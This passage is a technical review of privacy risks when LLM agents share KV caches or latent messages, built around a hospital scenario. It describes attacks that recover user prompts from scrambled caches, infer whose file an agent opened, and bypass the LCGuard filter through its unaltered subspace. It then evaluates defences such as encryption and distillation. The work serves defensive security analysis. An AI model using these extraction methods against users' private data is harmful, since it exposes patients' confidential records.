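Luo and colleagues had added the mask partly because repeated tokens make the shuffle invisible. It became the attacker's way in.

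Yi and colleagues ran the attack on eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters. A calibration prompt of 2,048 repeated tokens was enough in all 100 trials with one small model, and 1,024 were enough in 60. The attack then recovered every token in every complete block in 3,000 real user prompts. It didn't recover the order of the tokens within a block, so the researchers used a language model to predict it. Its predictions put only 28.6% of tokens in the right place and reproduced one prompt in 602 exactly. The reconstructed texts had an average similarity of 0.947 to the originals, but a random ordering of the same tokens scored 0.817.

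An attacker often doesn't need to know the order of the tokens. In another test, the attacker knew the wording of a request and had 100 candidates for the secret in it, such as a password, a name or a medical record number. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker picked the right candidate 97.5% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. An observer with a list of patients could use the same method to find out whose file the records agent had opened.

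The attack requires considerable access, since the attacker must be able to submit prompts and read the caches they produce under the same secrets that protect the victim's cache. KV-Cloak changes only the shuffle from block to block and reuses its other secrets. When Yi and colleagues replaced the reused secrets, the attack recovered 0.4% of tokens with its old calibration, but a new calibration restored recovery to 100%. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability.

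Other scrambling schemes also rely on the number of possible shuffles for security. *PermLLM* (2024), a method for running a model on private data held by someone else, puts that number above $2^{117}$ and concludes that an attacker has a negligible chance of guessing correctly. Yi and colleagues found that repeated tokens reduce PermLLM's possible row arrangements to a handful as well, although they didn't recover text from it. Thomas and colleagues had already defeated several shuffling schemes without guessing any order. If a scheme shuffles the numbers inside a vector, the attacker can cancel the effect of the shuffle by sorting both the intercepted vector and each candidate before comparing them.

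Yi and colleagues recommend ordinary encryption, with a check that rejects altered caches. Their version, VeilKV, rejected all 493,640 tampered inputs in their tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache, depending on prompt length, while KV-Cloak took about 33.

Encryption and scrambling don't limit what the desk agent can learn from the cache. Its model can't compute with a scrambled cache, so its software must hold the key, and unscrambling gives it the same raw cache it would have received without protection. In a chain of agents, every agent needs the key.

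### Training a filter against an attacker

To limit the receiver, the sender has to remove information that nobody can put back. LCGuard, the filter that Asif and colleagues designed, tries to learn which information to remove. It adds a correction to the key $\mathbf{k}$ at each position,

$$\mathbf{k}^{\text{san}} = \mathbf{k} + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{k})\big),$$

and does the same for the values with separate matrices. LN rescales the vector to a standard size, and GELU is a smooth function that makes the correction nonlinear. $W_1$ compresses the vector to a quarter of its width and $W_2$ expands it again. The receiver gets $\mathbf{k}^{\text{san}}$ and works with it directly, without a key.

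During training, the filter competes with a decoder that reads the filtered caches and tries to write out the private input. The two take turns. The decoder updates its weights to lower its reconstruction loss, then the filter updates its own weights $\phi$ to keep the task going well and make the decoder's loss higher:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_{\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{(i)}\Big].$$

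Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta$ sets how much privacy matters relative to the task. This rule comes from the paper's training algorithm. The paper also states the goal as a single minimax formula, but that formula has a plus sign before $\beta$, which would train the filter to help the decoder.

There are two versions. In the per-agent version, each filter trains against a decoder with access to one connection. In the full-system version, the filters train together against decoders with access to every message, to guard against secrets that are revealed only when several messages are combined. Training takes three to eight hours on H100 GPUs. Afterwards, the hospital would discard the decoders and keep the filters.

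The method needs training examples with the private part marked. For Ana, someone would have to decide whether "lithium" counts as private.

### The three benchmarks

Asif and colleagues tested LCGuard on scenarios from three existing benchmarks, which they converted into tasks for several agents, each with private inputs.

*PrivacyLens* (2024) measures whether a model respects privacy norms when it acts for a user. In its original form, a GPT-4 agent does most of the task and the model under test takes only the final action. The benchmark uses US privacy norms, so its results are weak evidence of what a patient elsewhere would expect.

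*AgentLeak* is the set of 1,000 scenarios El Yagoubi and colleagues used to find private fields in agents' messages. It can record seven kinds of communication, though their large-scale tests focused on three.

*MAGPIE* (2025) is the hardest of the three for a filter. Its 200 scenarios are negotiations, over matters such as university admissions or the division of resources, in which agents need each other's private information to reach a good agreement. Every scenario has a solution if the agents reveal everything. Gupta and colleagues point out that the benchmark attaches a penalty to each private item but doesn't specify who may receive it. It therefore can't represent a rule such as "the pharmacy may know about the lithium, but the billing office may not".

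### What the filter achieved

The main comparison is for a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on *PrivacyLens*.

| What the sender does | Attack success | Helpfulness | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the raw cache | 0.871 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Trains the agents' outputs (*PrivAct*) | 0.845 | 0.612 | 0.700 |
| Adds Gaussian noise | 0.332 | 0.285 | 0.420 |
| Filters each connection separately | 0.259 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
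| Filters the whole system together | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

The full-system filter cut attack success by three quarters and helpfulness by 9%. Noise gave somewhat less protection and removed most of the helpfulness. The attacker in these tests was a trained decoder, and noise might protect even less against a matching attack.

*PrivAct* (2026) trains a team of agents to prefer outputs that respect privacy. In its own tests, it reduced leakage by 12.32% with similar helpfulness. Here it hardly affected the attack, as expected, because it does not change the cache. Yet it scored 0.820 on the separate privacy measure, slightly above the full-system filter's 0.801. That measure follows *PrivAct*'s own evaluation, so an auditor who relied on it would have preferred *PrivAct*, even though its caches revealed the private input in 84.5% of cases.

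The value of $\beta$ lets the designer trade privacy for usefulness. The paper's sweep for the full-system filter gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Attack success | Helpfulness | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 0.05 | 0.520 | 0.775 | 0.745 |
| 0.25 | 0.320 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| 1 | 0.230 | 0.645 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.535 | 0.610 |

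Protection at first requires little loss of helpfulness. The step from 0 to 0.05 lowers attack success by 29 percentage points and helpfulness by 2.5 points, whereas the step from 1 to 2 lowers attack success by only 3.5 points and helpfulness by 11. The hospital could never reduce attack success to zero this way, and no row shows how often the decoder would succeed without any messages.

More complicated arrangements of agents leaked more. For Qwen3-8B on *PrivacyLens*, attack success with raw caches was 0.810 in a chain, 0.835 in a hierarchy and 0.870 in a graph. With the full-system filter, it was 0.320, 0.345 and 0.370. The chain had four agents and the others had five, so the extra agent may explain part of the difference. Asif and colleagues conclude that filtering connections separately becomes less adequate as paths multiply, but the evidence is weak because attack success rose almost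 as much from chain to graph with the full-system filter (5 percentage points) as with separate filters (5.5 points).

The filter adds little time. In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, sharing raw caches took 24% as long as exchanging text, and sharing filtered caches took 28%.

The result on *MAGPIE* is harder to explain. With Qwen3-14B, the filter reduced attack success from 0.855 to 0.260, but task accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.755. If the agents need each other's private information, hiding most of it should have lowered accuracy more. Perhaps they need only part of it, such as whether an offer is acceptable, and the filter keeps that part. Or the information may still be in the cache, in a form the decoder couldn't read.

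### What the filter leaves untouched

The filter's equation gives reason to suspect that much of the information is still there. The filter adds a correction to the original key, and only the correction goes through the filter's narrow middle. Asif and colleagues argue that this narrow middle limits what can pass through the filter, but the original key goes around it.

The correction can't even reach most of the key. Every correction is a combination of the columns of $W_2$, and there are only a quarter as many columns as the key has entries. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns are at right angles to all of them. Then $U^{\top}W_2 = 0$, and so

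$$U^{\top}\mathbf{k}^{\text{san}} = U^{\top}\mathbf{k}.$$

If the filter treats the 1,024 key numbers in a layer of Qwen3-4B as one vector, this recovers 768 numbers exactly as they were before filtering. Those 768 numbers would almost certainly be enough to tell one token from another, so an observer who has the filter's weights could run the usual matching attack on them and ignore the rest. Asif and colleagues tested only trained decoders, so their results don't show how the filter would perform against this attack. Keeping the filter's weights secret would make the attack harder, but a compromised sender would have them.

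It is also unclear which layers the filter covers. Asif and colleagues write that it acts on the final layer's keys and values, and its stated size, 16.8 million parameters at a width of 4,096, is exactly right for one layer. But their raw-sharing baseline is LatentMAS, which sends every layer. If the agents send the other 35 layers of Qwen3-4B unfiltered, an observer can look up the whole prompt from the first layer, whatever the filter does to the last. If they send only the final layer, the filter covers the whole message, but the raw-sharing figures are then for a method quite different from LatentMAS.

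### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the published numbers must be wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, helpfulness and attack success on *PrivacyLens* match those on *AgentLeak* to three decimal places, for all five methods and in every arrangement tested, even though the chains had different numbers of agents on the two benchmarks. Separate experiments wouldn't produce these 25 matching pairs, so some figures were probably copied from one benchmark to the other by mistake. Task accuracy and the privacy score do differ between the benchmarks, and the Qwen3-4B results don't have this problem.

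Asif and colleagues label the sweep over $\beta$ as Qwen3-4B, but it probably used Qwen3-8B, because the row for $\beta = 0$ matches their raw-sharing results for Qwen3-8B in every column. That row gives an attack success of 0.810, while raw sharing on Qwen3-4B had 0.871. Even a filter trained with $\beta = 0$ would normally change the cache a little, so the row may repeat the baseline. Their comparison of weak and strong decoders contains a row identical to the one for $\beta = 0.25$, so it probably used the larger model as well.

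The main comparison reports an attack success of 0.216 with a helpfulness of 0.710. In the sweep, reaching the same attack success would require a $\beta$ between 1 and 2 and would bring helpfulness below 0.645. The smaller model may have a better trade-off, but we can't confirm this from the sweep.

### Attackers trained after the filter

A filter can defeat the decoder it is trained against without removing any information. Suppose Ana takes one of four drugs and the decoder has learned to read which one from the cache. The filter could swap the four signals so that the decoder confidently names the wrong drug every time. The update rule would reward the filter for the decoder's very high loss. But a new decoder trained on the swapped signals would always identify the drug correctly.

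Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, observed this kind of failure in practice. They trained text classifiers to prevent an adversary from detecting demographic facts about the writers. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance on held-out development data. They then trained a new classifier on the finished representations of the same texts, and it detected the facts substantially better than chance. The result held for several tasks, datasets and demographic traits. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

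The equivalent test for LCGuard would be to freeze the filter and train new decoders on its output. Asif and colleagues don't describe such a test. They evaluated their decoders on held-out data, which checks whether a decoder works on new cases but not whether a different decoder would work better. They also used attack success to decide when to stop training, which could favour stopping when the decoder had not yet adapted to the filter's latest changes.

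Their comparison of three decoders, in which the larger ones succeeded more often, doesn't settle how well a filter would resist a decoder that it wasn't trained against. Helpfulness was 0.730 with the two weaker decoders and 0.725 with the strongest. A frozen filter would give the same helpfulness whichever decoder attacked it, so the small change suggests that they trained a separate filter against each decoder, although it could also be random variation between runs. The 0.216 probably also comes from a decoder that the filter was trained against, and a new decoder might succeed considerably more often.

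## How much of the cache the task needs

LCGuard starts from a complete cache and tries to remove the private part. The hospital could instead send a smaller cache. How much smaller depends on what the desk agent's model uses, because any part of Ana Ruiz's file that the model doesn't use adds exposure without improving the answer.

If a team does better with latent messages, the receiver may have used the facts in them, or it may do better with some cache in front of its own, whatever the contents. Accuracy alone can't show which is true. Two 2026 studies separated the two explanations by swapping the sender's message for a different one just before it reached the receiver.

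### Swapping in another example's cache

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) began with a task the receiver can't do alone. The sender reads four lines, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up signal word. The receiver sees only a question that gives one signal word and four names, and has to pick the matching name. Guessing is right a quarter of the time.

This task was run on three systems, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. The receiver got either the correct cache or one of three substitutes: a cache of neutral lines that couldn't be used to answer the question, the cache from a different example, or a cache of zeros. Each figure is the share of 1,500 answers that were correct.

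| System | Right cache | Neutral lines | Another example | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS (whole cache) | 100% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| KVComm (11 of 36 layers) | 32% | 24% | 23% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache (converted from Qwen2.5-7B) | 23% | 21% | 23% | 6% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver used the sender's facts every time. When the receiver got another example's cache, about 64% of its answers followed that example's facts, so it did worse than guessing. If the hospital's software mistakenly attached Ana's cache to another patient's conversation, the desk agent would probably answer from Ana's file. The LatentMAS result was nearly the same on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4, and accuracy was about 85% on Mistral-Nemo-12B. The result also held when the facts were in short paragraphs of prose.

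KVComm's receiver gained only 9 percentage points from having the right cache instead of another example's, about a tenth of the gain with LatentMAS. But KVComm's released code always sends the first layer, so an observer with the model's weights could still recover the whole prompt by lookup.

Cheng and colleagues tested Cache-to-Cache and detected no transfer of the sender's facts. The test may be unfair, because Cache-to-Cache was designed for models that have both read the same text. The result also doesn't show that the converted cache is secure, since an observer who intercepts it may be able to extract facts that the receiver failed to use.

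### When any cache will do

The results were very different on standard benchmarks, where the receiver reads the whole question itself. On MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2% with the right LatentMAS cache and 74.8% with the cache from a different question. On grade-school mathematics it scored 93.7% with either. A cache of zeros lowered its MedQA score by 14.7 points, and random numbers with the same average and spread as a real cache lowered it to zero. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it made little difference which question the cache came from. For a task like this, the hospital could send a fictional patient's cache with almost no loss of accuracy.

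Cheng and colleagues conclude that having the right cache adds less than 2.8 percentage points in all seven of their Qwen3 tests of this kind. They took that margin from the 2.8% gain over text teams that Zou and colleagues reported for LatentMAS, but that gain seems to be only about 1.5 points in absolute terms. Four of the seven tests also rule out an effect as large as 1.5 points. The clearest exception is Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics, where the right cache added a small but consistent 1.5 points.

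Zhang and Emu (2026) also tested LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* and included a condition with no message. This let them split the total effect into the part that a message from another example also produced and the part that required the correct message. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Right message vs none | Another example's message vs none | Right vs another example's |
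|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B still got four-fifths of its improvement when the message was about a different problem. This may be because a LatentMAS cache includes the earlier agents' instructions to plan, criticize and refine, which are the same for every problem.

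These samples are small. The 10-point gain is four problems out of 40, and most of the intervals for Qwen3-8B include zero. For Qwen3-4B, the value of the right message was above zero on both mathematics tests, though the interval for competition mathematics runs from 0.4 to 12.5 points. On grade-school mathematics, Cheng and colleagues had 2,500 answers per condition, compared with 300 here, so their estimate of 1.5 points is better for that model.

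Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a latent message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the receiver did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be chance. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, it did 10 points better with the sender's message, with an interval from 2.5 to 20. A separate agent can therefore help, but on some tasks the receiver might do as well without another agent's data.

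### A one-kilobyte message

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. A small trained network compresses the sender's internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers, which take up 1,024 bytes at 16 bits per number.

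| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts split between two agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| One agent knows which code to find, the other has the code table | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Science questions with one supporting fact per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In all three tasks, the content mattered and the receiver lacked something the sender had. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the code table, the receiver gave the new code every time.

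On the science questions, one message sent just before the final answer did better (87.8%) than four exchanges along the way (80.8%). The code task needed a request and then a reply, and a single late message left accuracy at 10.8%.

A kilobyte was enough partly because Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. For the science questions, they trained it to preserve the answer label, so the message may contain the sender's guess rather than its supporting fact. Identifying one of eight answers takes three bits, and the message can hold 8,192. They didn't measure what else the message contained, and they warn that a latent channel is not a privacy mechanism.

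### Discarding most of the prompt

*When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) shrinks a LatentMAS message by deleting most of the prompt's positions, which is called eviction. Its method, Orthogonal BackFill, then restores part of what eviction removed.

1. The agent processes its prompt and takes 40 latent steps as usual.
2. For each attention head, the software adds up how much attention the latent steps paid to each prompt position. It keeps the top 32 positions and deletes the rest.
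3. It takes the values at the deleted positions and removes whatever a combination of the kept values could already express.
4. It averages the remainder, giving more weight to positions that received more attention, and keeps only the average's component along the remainder's few strongest directions.
5. It scales the result by the attention the deleted positions received relative to the kept ones, and adds it to every kept value. The keys stay the same.

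For example, suppose the kept value is (1, 0) and the deleted one is (3, 2). The (3, 0) part of the deleted value is a multiple of the kept value, which leaves (0, 2). If the deleted position received half as much attention as the kept one, the software adds half of that, (0, 1), and the kept value becomes (1, 1).

Li and colleagues report keeping 9.9% to 20.2% of the prompt cache. They always keep 100 positions, 32 from each of three agents and four from the start of the chain, so the percentage varies only with prompt length. The agents also pass on all 120 latent steps, which make up most of what the last agent receives. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-4B.

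| Test | Whole cache | 32 positions per agent, with BackFill | Latent steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 89.0% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39.3% | 34.0% | 29.8% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 61.7% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 68.9% | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 58.2% | 59.7% | 61.7% |

BackFill beat plain deletion on all nine benchmarks for this model, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to deletion. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, deletion lowered accuracy by less than a point on average, so there was little to recover.

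Every agent in these tests had the question in its own prompt, so the deleted part of the cache contained no information the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues found that another question's cache works about as well under those conditions, so it is not surprising that a tenth of the right one does too. These results therefore don't show that the desk agent could manage with a tenth of Ana's file. A more relevant experiment for the hospital would evict part of the cache in a task like the one with the signal words, where the receiver depends on the sender's facts.

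Li and colleagues measured accuracy, message size and running costs, but not leakage, and there are reasons to expect a lot of it. The keys are unaltered, so an observer with the model's weights could identify the kept tokens from those in the first layer. Qwen3-4B has eight sets of keys and values per layer, and each can keep a different 32 positions, so together they could keep up to 256, more than the 162 tokens in an average hospital prompt. The software keeps the positions that received the most attention, and "lithium" would probably rank high in Ana's file. BackFill is also designed to restore some of the deleted information.

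### Distilling the prompt into 32 positions

In the hospital study, Wang and colleagues deleted the whole prompt from the message and trained a small network, the distiller, to pass on the useful part. When all the hospitals run the same model, their system, LatentDx, works as follows.

1. A hospital's agent processes its private prompt, which contains an old case and the new patient's symptoms. The full cache stays at the hospital.
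2. The software adds a marker for the start of the block.
3. The distiller takes the last hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ and turns it into an input vector, $\phi(\mathbf{h}) = W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{h})$.
4. The model processes this vector as if it were the next token, with the whole prompt available to its attention, and produces a new hidden state.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until there are 32 latent positions, and the software adds an end marker.
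6. The hospital sends the keys and values for those 34 positions only.
7. The host agent joins the blocks from three hospitals, reads the new patient's symptoms, and writes the name of a disease.

LatentMAS takes similar latent steps, but it calculates its matrix directly from the model's weights and sends the prompt's cache as well. The distiller's matrix $W$ has 6.56 million entries for Qwen3-4B, about 0.16% of the model's size, and training it takes 5.5 hours on one H100 GPU. Training adjusts only $W$ and the markers, to minimize

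$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p\big(y_t \mid Z_1, Z_2, Z_3,\, y_{<t}\big),$$

where $Z_1$ to $Z_3$ are the hospitals' blocks and $y_t$ are the tokens of the correct disease name. The loss has no term for privacy. It rewards the distiller for including anything that helps with the diagnosis and doesn't penalize it for including an address.

### What the messages add to the diagnosis

The table compares the host's results on 401 new patients. Macro F1 gives every disease the same weight, so it depends more on rare diseases than accuracy does. The judge is a language model that also accepts synonyms.

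| What the other hospitals send | Qwen3-4B: accuracy / macro F1 / judge | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy / macro F1 / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% / 0.47 / 66% | 39% / 0.34 / 57% |
| The old case's disease and a similarity score | 64% / 0.52 / 71% | 42% / 0.34 / 67% |
| The old case as text | 61% / 0.53 / 72% | 45% / 0.40 / 63% |
| Raw cache | 59% / 0.48 / 72% | 35% / 0.32 / 58% |
| Distilled block | 64% / 0.61 / 72% | 73% / 0.68 / 77% |

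On Qwen3-4B, raw caches improved accuracy by only two points over a hospital that searched its own records, even though they exposed nearly everything in the old cases. Each simulated hospital had seen most of the 235 diseases, so the host could often manage without the others. Wang and colleagues also divided the cases unevenly, so that each disease was concentrated in a few hospitals. Communication then improved accuracy much more, from 34% for a hospital working alone to 49% with raw caches, 55% with disease names and scores, and 59% with distilled blocks. This fits the audits, where content mattered when the receiver lacked it.

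The distilled block's advantage depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues compared the block with the best alternative on each measure by resampling the test patients 1,000 times. The differences and their 95% intervals are in percentage points, except for macro F1, where they are in hundredths.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.3 (−4.7 to +5.0) | +26.2 (+21.2 to +31.7) |
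| Macro F1 | +7.6 (+2.4 to +12.5) | +25.4 (+20.2 to +31.0) |
| Judge | +0.5 (−4.0 to +5.0) | +10.0 (+4.7 to +15.0) |

On Qwen3-4B, the block helps with rare diseases and otherwise performs as well as the best alternative. Wang and colleagues note that training was less stable on this model.

Part of the large gain on Llama-3.2-3B probably comes from learning to write the official disease names. When the disease and score were sent as text, the judge accepted 67% of answers but only 42% matched exactly. With the distilled block, the judge accepted 77% and 73% matched exactly. Training may also have taught the distiller to diagnose from symptoms, since every hospital's prompt includes the new patient's symptoms and the training set had 7,220 labelled cases. The text methods had no training. The block even scored 26 points higher than a method that searched all the hospitals' records together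 and gave the host the cases as text, a gap that is hard to explain by better communication alone.

To test whether training alone explains the result, Wang and colleagues trained a second network with the same loss and the same 32 positions. This network averaged the prompt's representation into one vector, then expanded it into 32. Accuracy was 3% on Qwen3-4B and 5% on Llama-3.2-3B, about what the models score with no retrieved cases. Generating the positions one by one, with access to the whole prompt, therefore matters a great deal. But a control that scores this low doesn't show how well a text method would do after the same training.

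A better check would be to apply the swap from the audits, keeping the new patient's symptoms in the hospital's prompt but replacing the old case with an irrelevant one, and measure how far accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues don't report this test, but they found that the judge's score on Llama-3.2-3B rose steadily as the number of hospitals increased from one to five, which suggests that the blocks also contain something from the old cases.

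### Room to spare

Under the attacks in the hospital study, the distilled block leaked far less than a raw cache, even though it was large enough to hold the file. The longest prompt the hospitals could use was 320 tokens, which can be encoded in about 690 bytes. The 5 MB block on Qwen3-4B can hold more than 7,000 times that much.

A model can also use such dense storage. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model, starting from that vector, reproduced a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models in the hospital study, could reproduce 1,024. Predictable language doesn't fully explain these results, because Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 792 tokens of random words.

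Kuratov and colleagues found each vector through a long search with access to the text, whereas the distiller computes its block in a single run. They say that networks that compress text without loss are usually limited to about ten tokens per vector. Even at that rate, 32 positions would hold 320 tokens, the length of the longest prompt in the hospital study.

The lower leakage must therefore come from what the distiller learned to put in the block. It was trained to help with one diagnosis, and it apparently left out most of the old patient's symptoms because they didn't help enough. A different task could change what the block needs to carry. For example, a distiller trained to draft referral letters would need to include the patient's name and address.

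### When the task needs the secret

No training method can hide a fact that the receiver's answer depends on. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) worked out how closely a sender can limit what it shares to what a task needs. The answer itself reveals information. If the desk agent tells Ana not to take ibuprofen, anyone who sees the reply can infer that she is more likely than average to take lithium or have kidney disease. Stadler and colleagues call this the task's fundamental leakage, because the sender can't prevent it without withholding the answer.

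They then measure what the message reveals beyond the answer. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $Z$ the message, and $S$ any other fact about the sender's input. A message meets their standard with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every such fact,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{guess } S \text{ correctly from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{guess } S \text{ correctly from } Y \text{ alone}]} \le 2^{\gamma}.$$

Their main theorem is that the message can't multiply the receiver's chance of finding the right answer by more than $2^{\gamma}$ either. If a hospital's block makes the host four times as likely to name the right disease, the block also makes some fact about the hospital's input at least four times as easy to guess, even for someone who already knows the diagnosis.

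The theorem assumes that the sender's input never completely rules out any answer. Diagnosis nearly meets this assumption, since an old case and a list of symptoms usually leave some doubt. The hospital doesn't know the correct diagnosis, so it can only send its best guess, which reveals something about its records that the correct diagnosis wouldn't. If the hospital suggests Marfan syndrome and the patient turns out to have something else, an observer learns that the hospital probably found a similar case of Marfan syndrome in its records.

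If the input fully determines the answer, the limit disappears. Suppose the hospital has a fixed rule that nobody on lithium may take ibuprofen. The records agent can apply the rule and send "no ibuprofen", which reveals nothing beyond the answer.

The theorem doesn't specify which fact leaks. The leaked fact may be harmless, and a designer can often protect a particular fact, such as an address, but protecting one may expose another. Stadler and colleagues trained image models to predict one attribute of a face, such as whether the person was smiling, while hiding the attribute that had leaked most. The hidden attribute leaked less, but in every case some other attribute leaked by a larger factor than the model improved at its task. A filter like LCGuard, which is trained to protect material marked as private, could similarly leak material nobody marked.

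### Sending a short answer in text

The hospitals could also send the old case's disease and a similarity score as plain text. On Qwen3-4B, this text matched the distilled block's accuracy overall but did worse on rare diseases. Naming one of 235 diseases takes about 8 bits, compared with 5 MB for the block.

The text always reveals the old patient's diagnosis, while the best attack on the block recovered it in 40% of cases, compared with 27% by guessing. For a hospital mainly concerned about that diagnosis, the block looks better, at least against the attacks tried so far. The text gives a firmer guarantee for everything else in the file, because a disease name from a fixed list can't contain an address, however skilled the observer is. Evidence that a block doesn't contain an address can only come from failed attacks.

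The search method is deterministic, so an observer who knows a patient's case could calculate the similarity score it would produce and compare it with the one the hospital sent. A match to several decimal places would be good evidence that the hospital has treated that patient. Rounding the score to "high" or "low" would remove most of that evidence.

A short answer works only if the sender knows what the receiver will need. The records agent can send "no ibuprofen" because it has Ana's question. In the signal-word task, the sender doesn't know which word the receiver will ask about, so it has to send all four pairs even though the receiver needs only one. A hospital could often avoid sending a whole file by sending the question to the agent that holds the file.
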